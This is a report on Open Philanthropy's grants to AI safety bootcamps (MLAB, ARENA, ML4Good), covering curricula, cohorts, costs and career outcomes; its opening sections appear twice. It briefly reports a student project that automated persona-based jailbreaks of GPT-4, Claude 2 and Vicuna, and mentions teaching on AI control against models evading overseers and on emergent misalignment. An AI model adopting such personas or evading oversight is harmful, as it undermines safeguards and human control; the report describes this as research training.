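# Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety training bootcamps: MLAB, ARENA and ML4Good

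## The funder and the first bootcamp, Redwood Research's MLAB

AI safety training bootcamps are short, full-time courses that teach practical machine learning to people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They last from about ten days to six weeks, and participants spend most of that time writing code. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), run in 2022 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, California, was an early and widely copied example. Its best-known successor is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in London, and ML4Good runs shorter courses around the world. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has supported all three organisations. People in the field disagree about whether such short courses produce researchers or mainly identify people who would have become researchers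 anyway, and the value of the grants depends heavily on the answer.

### Open Philanthropy and capacity building

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after MLAB had ended. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015.

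The bootcamp grants are part of what Open Philanthropy calls capacity building, which means bringing people into work on global catastrophic risks and supporting them there, rather than paying for the research itself. The team responsible was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", as staff noted in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question session about hiring. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many of the people in this report came through it.

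The current call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, invites proposals for training, events, groups and media, and directs most straightforward research elsewhere. An academic lab, for example, is unlikely to get general research funding through the programme but might get money to host a mentorship scheme. The call includes bootcamps among several forms of training and lists ML4Good as a past grantee. It also gives a two-week course in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, as a hypothetical example of what the team might fund.

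Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) is the fullest source for the reasoning behind this funding. Bergal works on the team, which by then had 11 staff and had given away more than $150 million in 2025. Her core multiplier argument is that spending a little time getting an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research nearly doubles your lifetime contribution, compared with spending that time on the research yourself. Bergal notes that this holds only if people as good as you can be persuaded, and if your own research would not have been unusually valuable.

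A bootcamp can add people to the field who would otherwise have done something else, or it can make people who were coming anyway faster and better at the job. Only the first adds a whole career to the field. Estimating that gain requires knowing what share of participants entered the field and what share would have entered without the course, but nobody observes the second share.

Open Philanthropy's surveys give indirect evidence of MLAB's influence on careers. In 2020 and 2023, the funder asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents listed, without prompting, something Open Philanthropy was funding among their top four influences. Of the 329 respondents, 82 named university groups, the most common answer, while 66 named the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and seven (2%) named MLAB or REMIX, a later Redwood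 bootcamp on interpretability.

Seven people is a better result than it looks, because MLAB had places for only about 70 over its two runs, far fewer than the university groups reached, and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, a period that barely included MLAB. But Bergal also warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through capacity-building organisations, and that knowing who was asking may have influenced their answers. The survey also covered only people already in the field or close to it, so it doesn't show how many bootcamp graduates left, or how many of the seven would have entered the field without MLAB.

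## The funder and the first bootcamp, Redwood Research's MLAB

AI safety training bootcamps are full-time courses that teach practical machine learning to people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The courses last from about ten days to six weeks and consist mostly of writing code. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran an early and much-copied one in 2022, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Its best-known successor is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in London, and ML4Good runs shorter courses around the world. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has supported all three organisations. The value of its grants depends heavily on whether courses this short turn participants into researchers or mainly select people who would have become researchers anyway,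 and people in the field disagree about which is true.

### Open Philanthropy and capacity building

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was still called Open Philanthropy throughout MLAB, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015.

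Open Philanthropy calls grants of this kind capacity building, meaning that they bring people into work on global catastrophic risks and support them there, rather than paying for the research itself. The team responsible for them was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to staff in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question session about hiring. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and MLAB recruited largely from it.

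The current call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers training, events, groups and media, and mostly leaves research to other programmes. For instance, an academic lab is unlikely to get general research funding this way but might get money for a mentorship scheme it hosts. Bootcamps are one of several forms of training included. The call lists ML4Good as a past grantee, and the hypothetical projects the team might fund include a two-week course in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings.

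Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) is the fullest source on the reasoning behind this funding. Bergal works on the team, which by then had 11 staff and had given away more than $150 million in 2025. The core of the case is a multiplier argument that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research, instead of spending that time on the research, nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

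A bootcamp can bring in people who would otherwise have done something else, or it can make people who were already going to enter the field faster and better at the job. Only the first adds a whole career to the field. To estimate that gain, a funder would need to know the share of participants who entered the field and the share who would have entered without the course, which nobody observes.

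The funder's surveys give indirect evidence. In 2020 and 2023, the team asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named, without prompting, something Open Philanthropy was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 82 of 329 respondents, and 66 named the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Seven people, or 2%, named MLAB or REMIX, a later Redwood bootcamp on interpretability.

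Seven people is a stronger result than it looks, because MLAB had places for only about 70 over its two runs, far fewer than the university groups reached. The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so MLAB only just fell inside the window. But Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through capacity-building organisations, and that knowing who was asking may have primed them. The survey covered only people already in the field or close to it. It can't show how many bootcamp graduates went elsewhere, or how many of the seven would have entered the field anyway.

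The funder does not appear to have published a separate case for bootcamps. The closest is Bergal, who speculated, based on anecdotes, that in-person programmes with peers at a similar stage lead people to take a career change seriously when they had previously engaged with the subject only in the abstract. This claim is about motivation and would apply equally well to a retreat with no coding.

One reader of Bergal's essay objected that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, so funders should spend less on beginners. Another reader answered that newcomers can use those systems to fill gaps in their knowledge and don't need five years of experience to contribute.

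### What a strong programmer lacks

Open Philanthropy funded career changes before any of these courses existed. In June 2018 it recommended $150,000 for a retraining project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation in Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018). MIRI planned to give programmers stipends, structure and guidance so that they could leave their jobs and study full-time, and expected each transition to take three to six months. A bootcamp covers part of the same transition in a few weeks, in a classroom.

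The training usually prepares people to work as research engineers, who turn questions about models into experiments and run them. Redwood's first big project is an example of this work. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled how the staff tried to build a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, robust enough that a language model continuing snippets of fan fiction would never describe an injury. The staff hired people to trick the system, then tried to make the classifier more robust, and repeated this many times.

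A good web developer would struggle with much of this at first. Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, but a training run with a mistake in it often finishes without an error message and produces a somewhat worse model. The engineer then has to work out whether the problem is in the data, the code or the settings. The code also operates on large multidimensional arrays of numbers, and following it takes linear algebra and calculus that many professional programmers have never needed at work.

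### Three weeks in Berkeley

Redwood Research was a young organisation when it began teaching. In October 2021 it had ten staff, including Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was on its board.

At 19, Shlegeris had attended App Academy, a commercial coding bootcamp, and he wanted to reproduce it for machine learning. He said on the podcast that he had been impressed by the energy of people who badly wanted a new career, and by having others around who could help a stuck programmer, which made it possible to work for hours without interruption. He designed the MLAB curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of App Academy.

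Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, held the first MLAB on 3–22 January 2022. They expected to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" and cover all their expenses, but 28 people attended. The bootcamp took place at Constellation, a shared office where staff of several safety organisations, including Open Philanthropy, often worked.

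Redwood Research's advertisement for the next run, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, outlines the course. After preparatory exercises in PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, participants spent the first week building the basic machinery themselves. They wrote a renderer, a program that draws images, to practice array programming. They also wrote every layer of ResNet, an image-recognition network, and loaded the weights (the numbers a network learns) from a trained copy. This is a neat exercise because participants can test their own work. If a layer is wrong, the network will usually misidentify pictures it should get right.

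They also wrote their own small version of PyTorch, concentrating on backpropagation. Training adjusts each weight *w* by the rule *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error on a batch of examples and η, the learning rate, scales each adjustment. Backpropagation finds ∂*L*/∂*w* for millions of weights at once by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. PyTorch normally does this automatically. Participants then tested different values of settings such as η to see which trained the model best.

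The second week covered transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Participants built the early models BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned them on new text and tried interpretability techniques. The third week covered splitting a large model across several processors, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and its use on language models, and more interpretability. An optional day covered "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A fourth week, also optional, was for projects and question sessions with alignment researchers.

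Very little of this is about alignment, and participants remarked on it. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on real models takes the same skills as understanding those models in general, so people might as well study the models first and apply the knowledge later. He thought the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs outside Redwood would be "not that different". MLAB therefore also prepared its graduates for ordinary industry jobs, and the course itself did not require them to go into safety work.

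Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. Redwood Research did not expect everyone to finish everything. Shlegeris preferred small, carefully ordered exercises to reading papers or reproducing them in full, because learners find out much sooner whether something small works.

### Who came, and where they went

For MLAB, Redwood Research wanted strong programmers who had about a year of university-level applied mathematics and already knew what an eigenvector was. Applicants took online tests and then had an interview. The first round had many more applicants than places, and selection strongly favoured those who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism. This makes MLAB's results hard to interpret, because a course that admits able people who already intend to enter a field will have impressive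 alumni even if it teaches them little.

Redwood reported that participants rated the first run highly. In the closing survey, many said they had enjoyed building things more than they expected, and several who had feared that their background was too strong or too weak found the material useful anyway. Redwood collected these answers itself and published them in an advertisement. They are good evidence that people liked MLAB, but they reveal little about what participants could do afterwards.

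Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who chose a job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the group were students who could not start work immediately, which leaves nine or ten who could. If the four offers went to people in that smaller group, Redwood tried to hire roughly four in ten of them. It also hired three of the teaching assistants, and for them, at least, the bootcamp worked as a long job interview.

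Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, first came to Redwood to write exercises for MLAB and help teach it, and Redwood then moved him to research. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before serving as a TA at a Redwood bootcamp. He then interned at Redwood and later took a job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on technical safety grants. His account is one of the testimonials Bergal collected, which she describes as to some extent cherry-picked. When she asked him what had mattered most, he named the AI safety community at Harvard and the retreat where he was offered the TA role.

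Redwood does not appear to have published a count of how many MLAB participants now work on AI safety, so the only overall evidence is Shlegeris's impression. He said in 2026 that many of them do, "Maybe the majority", and that MLAB obviously made no difference to the path of many of these. He was speaking from memory and got other details wrong, recalling about 40 participants and a start in December 2021.

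His account of the motive is more useful than the estimate. He told Greenblatt that about 70% of the point was to help people who were already interested in safety get jobs in it and do them better. Winning over the undecided was the smaller part. He did remember one young trader at a quantitative finance firm who warned on arrival that he was very unlikely to give up his salary, but who years later was doing safety work at an AI company. But Redwood was mostly aiming for the kind of gain that the multiplier argument captures least well. Helping an interested person find a safety job six months sooner counts for much less than helping someone who would never have found one without MLAB, which counts as an extra career.

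### The second run and the money

Redwood Research planned the second MLAB for 15 August to 2 September 2022, with about 40 places and more systematic teaching on the interpretability of transformers. It offered to pay for travel, housing and food, and paid the TAs. Redwood never ran a third MLAB. It later said, without giving a reason, that it had no plans for another, and it offered the curriculum on request. It continued teaching briefly with REMIX in the winter of 2022–23, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe growing doubts at that time about interpretability research, the subject REMIX taught. Those doubts may explain why Redwood did not repeat REMIX, but they don't explain why it ended MLAB, which Shlegeris still thinks went well.

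Open Philanthropy funded Redwood, which ran the bootcamp, throughout this period. It made four general-support grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, according to grant text that Longterm Wiki reproduces. In August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and it later added $5.3 million. Redwood could spend this $25.42 million of general support on research, salaries or teaching as it chose. None of the grant descriptions mentions MLAB, and no grant earmarked for it is publicly known. The bootcamp's cost, in total or per participant, is not public.

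### The two-week version

People wanted to copy MLAB almost at once. In comments on the advertisement for the second run, readers asked for the exercises to work through alone, and one was considering an unofficial version in Finland. The material was not yet public. Even so, a Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp was advertised for spring 2023, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative ran bootcamps in Massachusetts, and ARENA adopted much of the curriculum in London.

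Rio P, one of the organisers, advertised a smaller version in Oxford, lasting two weeks from 23 September to 7 October, with just under ten participants and two or three TAs. The first week kept the core of the original course: a simple raytracer (a type of renderer), ResNet, backpropagation, training and a GPT model. The second week had three days on transformer interpretability and two on reinforcement learning. The timetable no longer included BERT or the sessions on splitting models across processors.

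The organisers paid for housing for people from outside Oxford, but covered travel only within the UK. An ordinary computer processor was enough for the exercises on seven of the ten teaching days. On the other three, the organisers preferred but did not require a graphics processor, the expensive chip needed for large-scale training. Because the curriculum was already written, a small group could run the course with a room, a few capable TAs and two weeks' housing.

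## ARENA's grants, curriculum and cohorts

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, took much of its early curriculum from MLAB and from a deep-learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Redwood stopped after two runs of MLAB, but McDougall and his successors had run ARENA eight times by the summer of 2026. By then, Open Philanthropy's grants had grown from $18,800 to more than $1 million.

### The grants

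| Date | Recipient | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 | Risks from advanced AI |
| 2023, probably May | Conjecture | $223,569 | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 | Risks from advanced AI |
| November 2023 | ARENA | £100,000 ($127,350) | Risks from advanced AI |
| July 2024 | ARENA | £245,895 ($318,272) | Capacity building |
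| January 2025 | ARENA | £845,790 ($1,037,061; first listed as £817,200) | Capacity building |

Two of the 2023 grants for ARENA went to other organisations. Open Philanthropy gave one to Conjecture, a London AI company that was to host the programme, and the other to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helps people enter the field. It awarded the second in May 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023). Open Philanthropy described the two grants as a pair, so it probably made the Conjecture grant at about the same time.

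The six grants total about $1.87 million, using Open Philanthropy's dollar figure for the November 2023 grant. More than half of this is the January 2025 grant, which the funder raised slightly that May, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The total probably leaves out some later funding. In its report on the eighth cohort, held in mid-2026, ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving for its support but gave no amount.

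The 2023 grants came under Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI. Starting with the July 2024 grant, ARENA came under capacity building instead, as Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records. Open Philanthropy's stated aim also became slightly more specific, from helping people interested in AI safety improve their technical skills in the first grant to supporting a programme for people who would go on to contribute "directly to AI alignment in technical roles" by 2024.

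That phrase is the closest any of the grant descriptions comes to stating an expected result. Each description is a few sentences long, and none gives a number of places, a target for the number of graduates who find safety jobs, or a reason for renewing the grant. An outsider can see that the funder kept paying, and paid more each time after 2023, but not what results it hoped for or whether it got them.

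### What participants study

Recent cohorts have met at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. Its other occupants include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several research fellowships. The course takes five weeks, and people who already know the basics can skip the first.

That optional week covers much of the same material as the start of MLAB: PyTorch, image-recognition networks, optimisation and backpropagation. In the eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, 25 of the 27 people who started took it.

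The following week covers transformers and interpretability. Participants build GPT-2 from scratch, then study trained models with TransformerLens, a software library that gives access to a network's intermediate results. They learn to use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those results. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the network must contain some information about which are true, although it might not use it. Participants also learn about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first network's activity into many features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that people will be able to interpret each feature.

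Reinforcement learning comes next. Participants write a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves each estimate towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. They also write proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected but limits how much any one update can change the agent's behaviour. PPO leads on to language models, because developers have used it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward.

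The week on LLM evaluations covers tests of what a large language model can do and how it tends to behave. Participants start with threat modelling, working out what harm a model could do and what evidence would show that it was able or inclined to do it. They then write multiple-choice questions, use a language model to generate more, and run the test with Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Later in the week they build and evaluate agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and act over many steps.

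Participants spend the last week on a capstone project. ARENA encourages them to replicate a research paper and extend it if they can, but also accepts other well-defined projects. One project from ARENA 2.0 automated a way of getting chatbots to adopt personas that ignore their safeguards. It produced harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna in tests covering 43 categories of misuse, according to O'Rourke and McDougall, who reviewed that cohort. Since 2025 the capstone week has also included careers talks and conversations with alumni, because earlier participants had found the end of the course abrupt.

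Most days before the capstone start with a lecture, then participants work through exercises in pairs. At ARENA 8.0, they could call a TA over through Slack. They also filled in a two-minute form at the end of each day, and ARENA used their feedback on partners in an algorithm that chose later pairs. At least two guest speakers came each week. The lectures drew the most complaints about teaching, usually that they were rushed, although about as many participants praised them.

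### An exercise in interpretability

ARENA used the same exercise, on indirect object identification, as a sample of its teaching in its calls for applicants to ARENA 2.0 in 2023 and ARENA 9.0 in 2026. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". The task is to find which parts of the network produce that answer.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. That makes 144 heads to investigate. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, so participants can measure its preference for the right answer with a single number:

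*D* = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

A transformer adds the outputs of all its components into a running total and computes the logits from that total. If participants hold the final rescaling step fixed, *D* splits into one contribution from each component:

*D* = Σ *c*ᵢ · (*u*_Mary − *u*_John).

Here *c*ᵢ is the output of component *i* at the last word, and *u*_Mary and *u*_John are the lists of numbers the model uses to score the two names. A head with a large positive term pushes the answer directly towards Mary.

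This misses heads that matter only because later heads use their output. To find them, participants run the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the bag, so that the right answer is now John. They run the second sentence again, but replace the output of one head with the output they saved from the first sentence. The method is called activation patching, and its result is the share of the original preference that comes back:

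(*D*_patched − *D*_second) / (*D*_first − *D*_second).

Suppose *D* is 3 for the first sentence, −3 for the second, and 0 after the replacement. The share is then (0 + 3) / (3 + 3), or one half, so this one head carries much of the relevant information. A refinement called path patching replaces the head's output only along the route to one chosen later component, which shows where the information goes.

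Redwood researchers repeated this across the network and in 2022 published a fairly readable account of how it produces the answer. Some attention heads respond to John appearing twice. Their output makes later heads attend less to John, and those later heads copy the other name, Mary, into the answer.

A web developer who finishes this exercise has learned to examine the inside of a trained model and test a claim about it, which is much closer to alignment research than building an image classifier. But someone else supplied the question, the method and the answer. ARENA suggests that participants could use the capstone week to apply the method to a different behaviour or to improve path patching. Only then would they have to work without a known result to check against.

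### How the course changed

ARENA 2.0 ran for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, in a Moorgate office it shared with MATS, a mentored research fellowship. Participants spent five days on basics, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on "training at scale", which covered splitting the training of large models across many processors. They spent the remaining days on the capstone. Participants thought the chapter on scale was poorly structured, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move its most important parts into other chapters.

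They also worried that the course contained too much mechanistic interpretability. The subject suits a classroom, since experiments need few resources and give quick results. But they thought it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. If they were right, a bootcamp affects which problems its graduates choose as well as how well they work on them, and its funders indirectly influence the field's research agenda.

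ARENA planned its third cohort as a four-week course at LISA in January 2024. It was much smaller, with 11 participants. Later that year a new team tripled the intake to 33 for ARENA 4.0, lengthened the course to five weeks and added the week on evaluations. ARENA explained that evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and that it knew of no good teaching material on them. The course changed little over the next three cohorts, except that reinforcement learning moved ahead of evaluations.

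The biggest revision came in early 2026, between the seventh and eighth cohorts. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science with five new sets of exercises, which ARENA lists in its report on 7.0. One is on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The others cover the causes of misaligned behaviour, interpreting reasoning models, "LLM psychology", and agents that investigate other models. The team also added material on reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Another addition covers AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers.

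MLAB participants had remarked on how little of their course was about alignment. That complaint would be hard to make about ARENA in 2026, but fitting in all the material is now difficult. Each of the five new sets takes one or two days, so the whole chapter would fill one to two weeks. Some participants at ARENA 8.0 already got only about halfway through the planned interpretability material, and one questioned whether interpretability still deserved so much of the course, given what the field was now working on.

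### Cohorts and selection

| Cohort | Dates | Applications | Selected | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Before May 2023 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | Not known | Not known | At least 16 |
| 3.0 | Early 2024 | Not known | Not known | 11 |
| 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 33 |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | About 350 | 33 | 28 |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 27 |
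| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | About 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 27, of whom 26 finished |
| 9.0 | 5 October–6 November 2026 (planned) | Not known | Not known | About 30 (planned) |

The figure for 2.0 counts the people who answered the closing survey. ARENA had expected 15 to 25 participants. The six cohorts from 3.0 to 8.0 total 154 people, with only finishers counted for 8.0. ARENA had therefore taught at least 170 people by the summer of 2026, not including the first cohort.

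ARENA reported about 350 applications for 5.0 at the time, but about 330 in a later comparison. For 8.0, it wrote in its summary that it had made 30 offers, but further down that it had selected 35 people, eight of whom could not attend. The figure of 35 matches the 27 who started. The figure of 30 might leave out offers made later to replace people who dropped out, but ARENA doesn't explain the difference. Either way, it selected about 5% or 6% of applicants for 8.0, compared with 9% to 11% in the four previous rounds.

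Applicants fill in a form, take a programming test and have an online interview. ARENA looks for good Python programmers who know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and who are likely to work on safety rather than on AI development in general. It says it is not a true entry-level programme. It advertises mainly in places where people interested in safety will see it, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list. Those who get in have about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises.

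ARENA's participants have varied more between cohorts than its selection process has. Ten of the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 had worked as software engineers for more than four years. For 5.0, the organisers deliberately chose more experienced people, and 11 of the 28 had doctorates or were studying for them. The next cohort ranged from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old professional, according to ARENA. In 8.0, only four participants had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, while 12 had doctorates or were working towards them.

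Eight of the 26 participants who finished ARENA 8.0 were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived, so it is hard to credit ARENA with bringing them into the field.

### The cost of a place

A reader of the 4.0 report objected that no one could judge the programme's cost-effectiveness without knowing how much money had gone into it. ARENA replied, without giving a figure, that its marginal cost per participant was relatively low because it paid for travel and accommodation but not stipends.

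The grants allow a rough estimate of funding per participant. In its report on 7.0, ARENA called that cohort arguably the most successful of "our 2025 grant period". Open Philanthropy had awarded ARENA its largest grant in January 2025, three months before 5.0 began, so the period probably included 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0. Those cohorts had 28 + 27 + 29 = 84 participants, so £845,790 comes to about £10,100 ($12,300) each.

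This assumes that the grant paid only for those three cohorts and that no other funder contributed. If some of it also paid for 8.0, the average would fall, to about £7,700 if it covered all 26 finishers. If ARENA had other donors, the true cost was higher. The estimate also treats the whole grant as spending on people who came to London, although ARENA spent staff time on exercises and a website that anyone can use for free. One more place would cost less than the average, since a 30th participant needs a bed and meals but no new curriculum.

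Similar calculations for other cohorts give a wide range of costs per person. If the July 2024 grant paid for 4.0 alone, each of its 33 places cost about £7,500. Accommodation may explain part of the later increase. Participants in 4.0 had complained about maintenance problems and long journeys, so ARENA raised its housing budget, and for 7.0 it housed everyone in a single block near LISA, which cost slightly more. If the two grants to Conjecture and AI Safety Support paid only for 2.0, and that cohort had 16 to 25 members, they came to between $15,000 and $23,000 per person. O'Rourke and McDougall described 2.0 as "quite expensive" to run. It was a week longer than the current course, and ARENA had planned to pay participants stipends of $3,000 to $4,500, from which they would pay for their own housing.

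These figures exclude what participants gave up to attend. ARENA now covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals but pays no stipend. A software engineer on £60,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave loses about £5,800 in salary before tax, which raises the full cost of their place from about £10,000 to about £16,000.

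## What ARENA's participants gained and where they went

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and on the last day, and publishes the results for each cohort. Participants rate their skills from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert) and guess how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. There is no control group of similar people who spent those five weeks on something else. ARENA reports no test of skill at the end, so almost all the evidence about what participants learned is self-reported.

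### What participants thought they had learned

All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 answered both surveys. ARENA reported that their average rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for LLM evaluations. It also rose from 4.3 to 7.0 for PyTorch and from 5.7 to 8.0 for the fundamentals of neural networks. The previous three cohorts used the same scale and had similar results.

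| Cohort | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | LLM evaluations | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

Participants were more confident about particular tasks than about whole subjects. In ARENA 8.0, their confidence that they could build a DQN agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and for PPO from 2.9 to 7.6, but they finished at only 6.0 for reinforcement learning in general. Both results are believable, since someone who built a DQN agent two weeks ago has good reason to think they could do it again, and has also seen how much of the subject the course left out. But the task questions cover exactly what ARENA drills, so high ratings on them don't show that participants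 could do anything else.

The comparison also depends on the first rating being accurate. Some participants in 6.0 told ARENA that they only realised during the course how little they had known at the start, which would make the recorded gain too small. ARENA then began asking participants on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly. In 8.0, most thought they had been about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would make the recorded gain too large. Still, a rise of around three points in every subject is large enough that some of it is almost certainly real.

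### Ten weeks alone

The estimates of self-study time are ARENA's attempt at a counterfactual. In 8.0, participants thought that reaching the same level alone would have taken 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations:

2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks.

ARENA covers this in four taught weeks, so on these figures it saves each person 5.6 weeks. Reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of those weeks and evaluations for only 0.3, or about a day and a half of work. Participants in ARENA 8.0 said the evaluations exercises were less polished than the others and gave less feedback on whether they were on the right track. They felt they could have learned much of the material on their own.

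But evaluations was also the technical subject in which participants' self-ratings rose most and ended highest. People can improve a lot during a course they barely needed, so the skill ratings are poor evidence of what ARENA added.

Participants' estimate of how long they would need to learn the interpretability material alone was above three weeks in every cohort from 4.0 to 7.0, then fell to 2.4 weeks in 8.0. ARENA doesn't explain the drop. The estimate for reinforcement learning rose slightly, which counts against the idea that better AI tutors had made self-study easier. Another possibility is that some people in 8.0 got through only half the interpretability material, so they were estimating for less material.

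All of these figures depend on the assumption that participants would have studied the material without ARENA. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the main benefit was less the speed of learning than the structure and motivation for it "to actually happen". The course is worth far more than 5.6 weeks to someone like that, but it may be worth less to someone about to start a job where they would have learned the same things from colleagues.

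### Jobs on the last day

Six people left ARENA 8.0 with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had reported an offer yet. Of the rest, eight were applying for safety jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity.

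| Cohort | Participants surveyed | Confirmed full-time safety posts | Held before the course | Openings credited to ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | Most | Not stated |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | Not stated | At least 2 hiring processes and a part-time job |
| 7.0 | 29 | None reported | – | 1 hiring process |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | All 6 | 2 hiring processes |

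That makes 22 confirmed posts among 143 people. At least 11 of them predate the course, if "most" of the eight in 5.0 means five or more. So at most 11 people, or about 8%, could have found a full-time post through ARENA by the last day. The true number is probably lower, because ARENA did not say when the four people in 4.0 got their offers, and some of those in 6.0 may have been continuing work they already had.

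The last day is too early for a reliable count, though, because hiring takes months and many participants had not yet applied for anything. In its call for applicants to the seventh cohort, ARENA said that alumni had gone on to MATS and two other research fellowships, LASR Labs and Pivotal. It said that others had become engineers at Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that some had founded organisations. ARENA did not say how many alumni had done each of these, and it does not appear to have published a later survey of its alumni.

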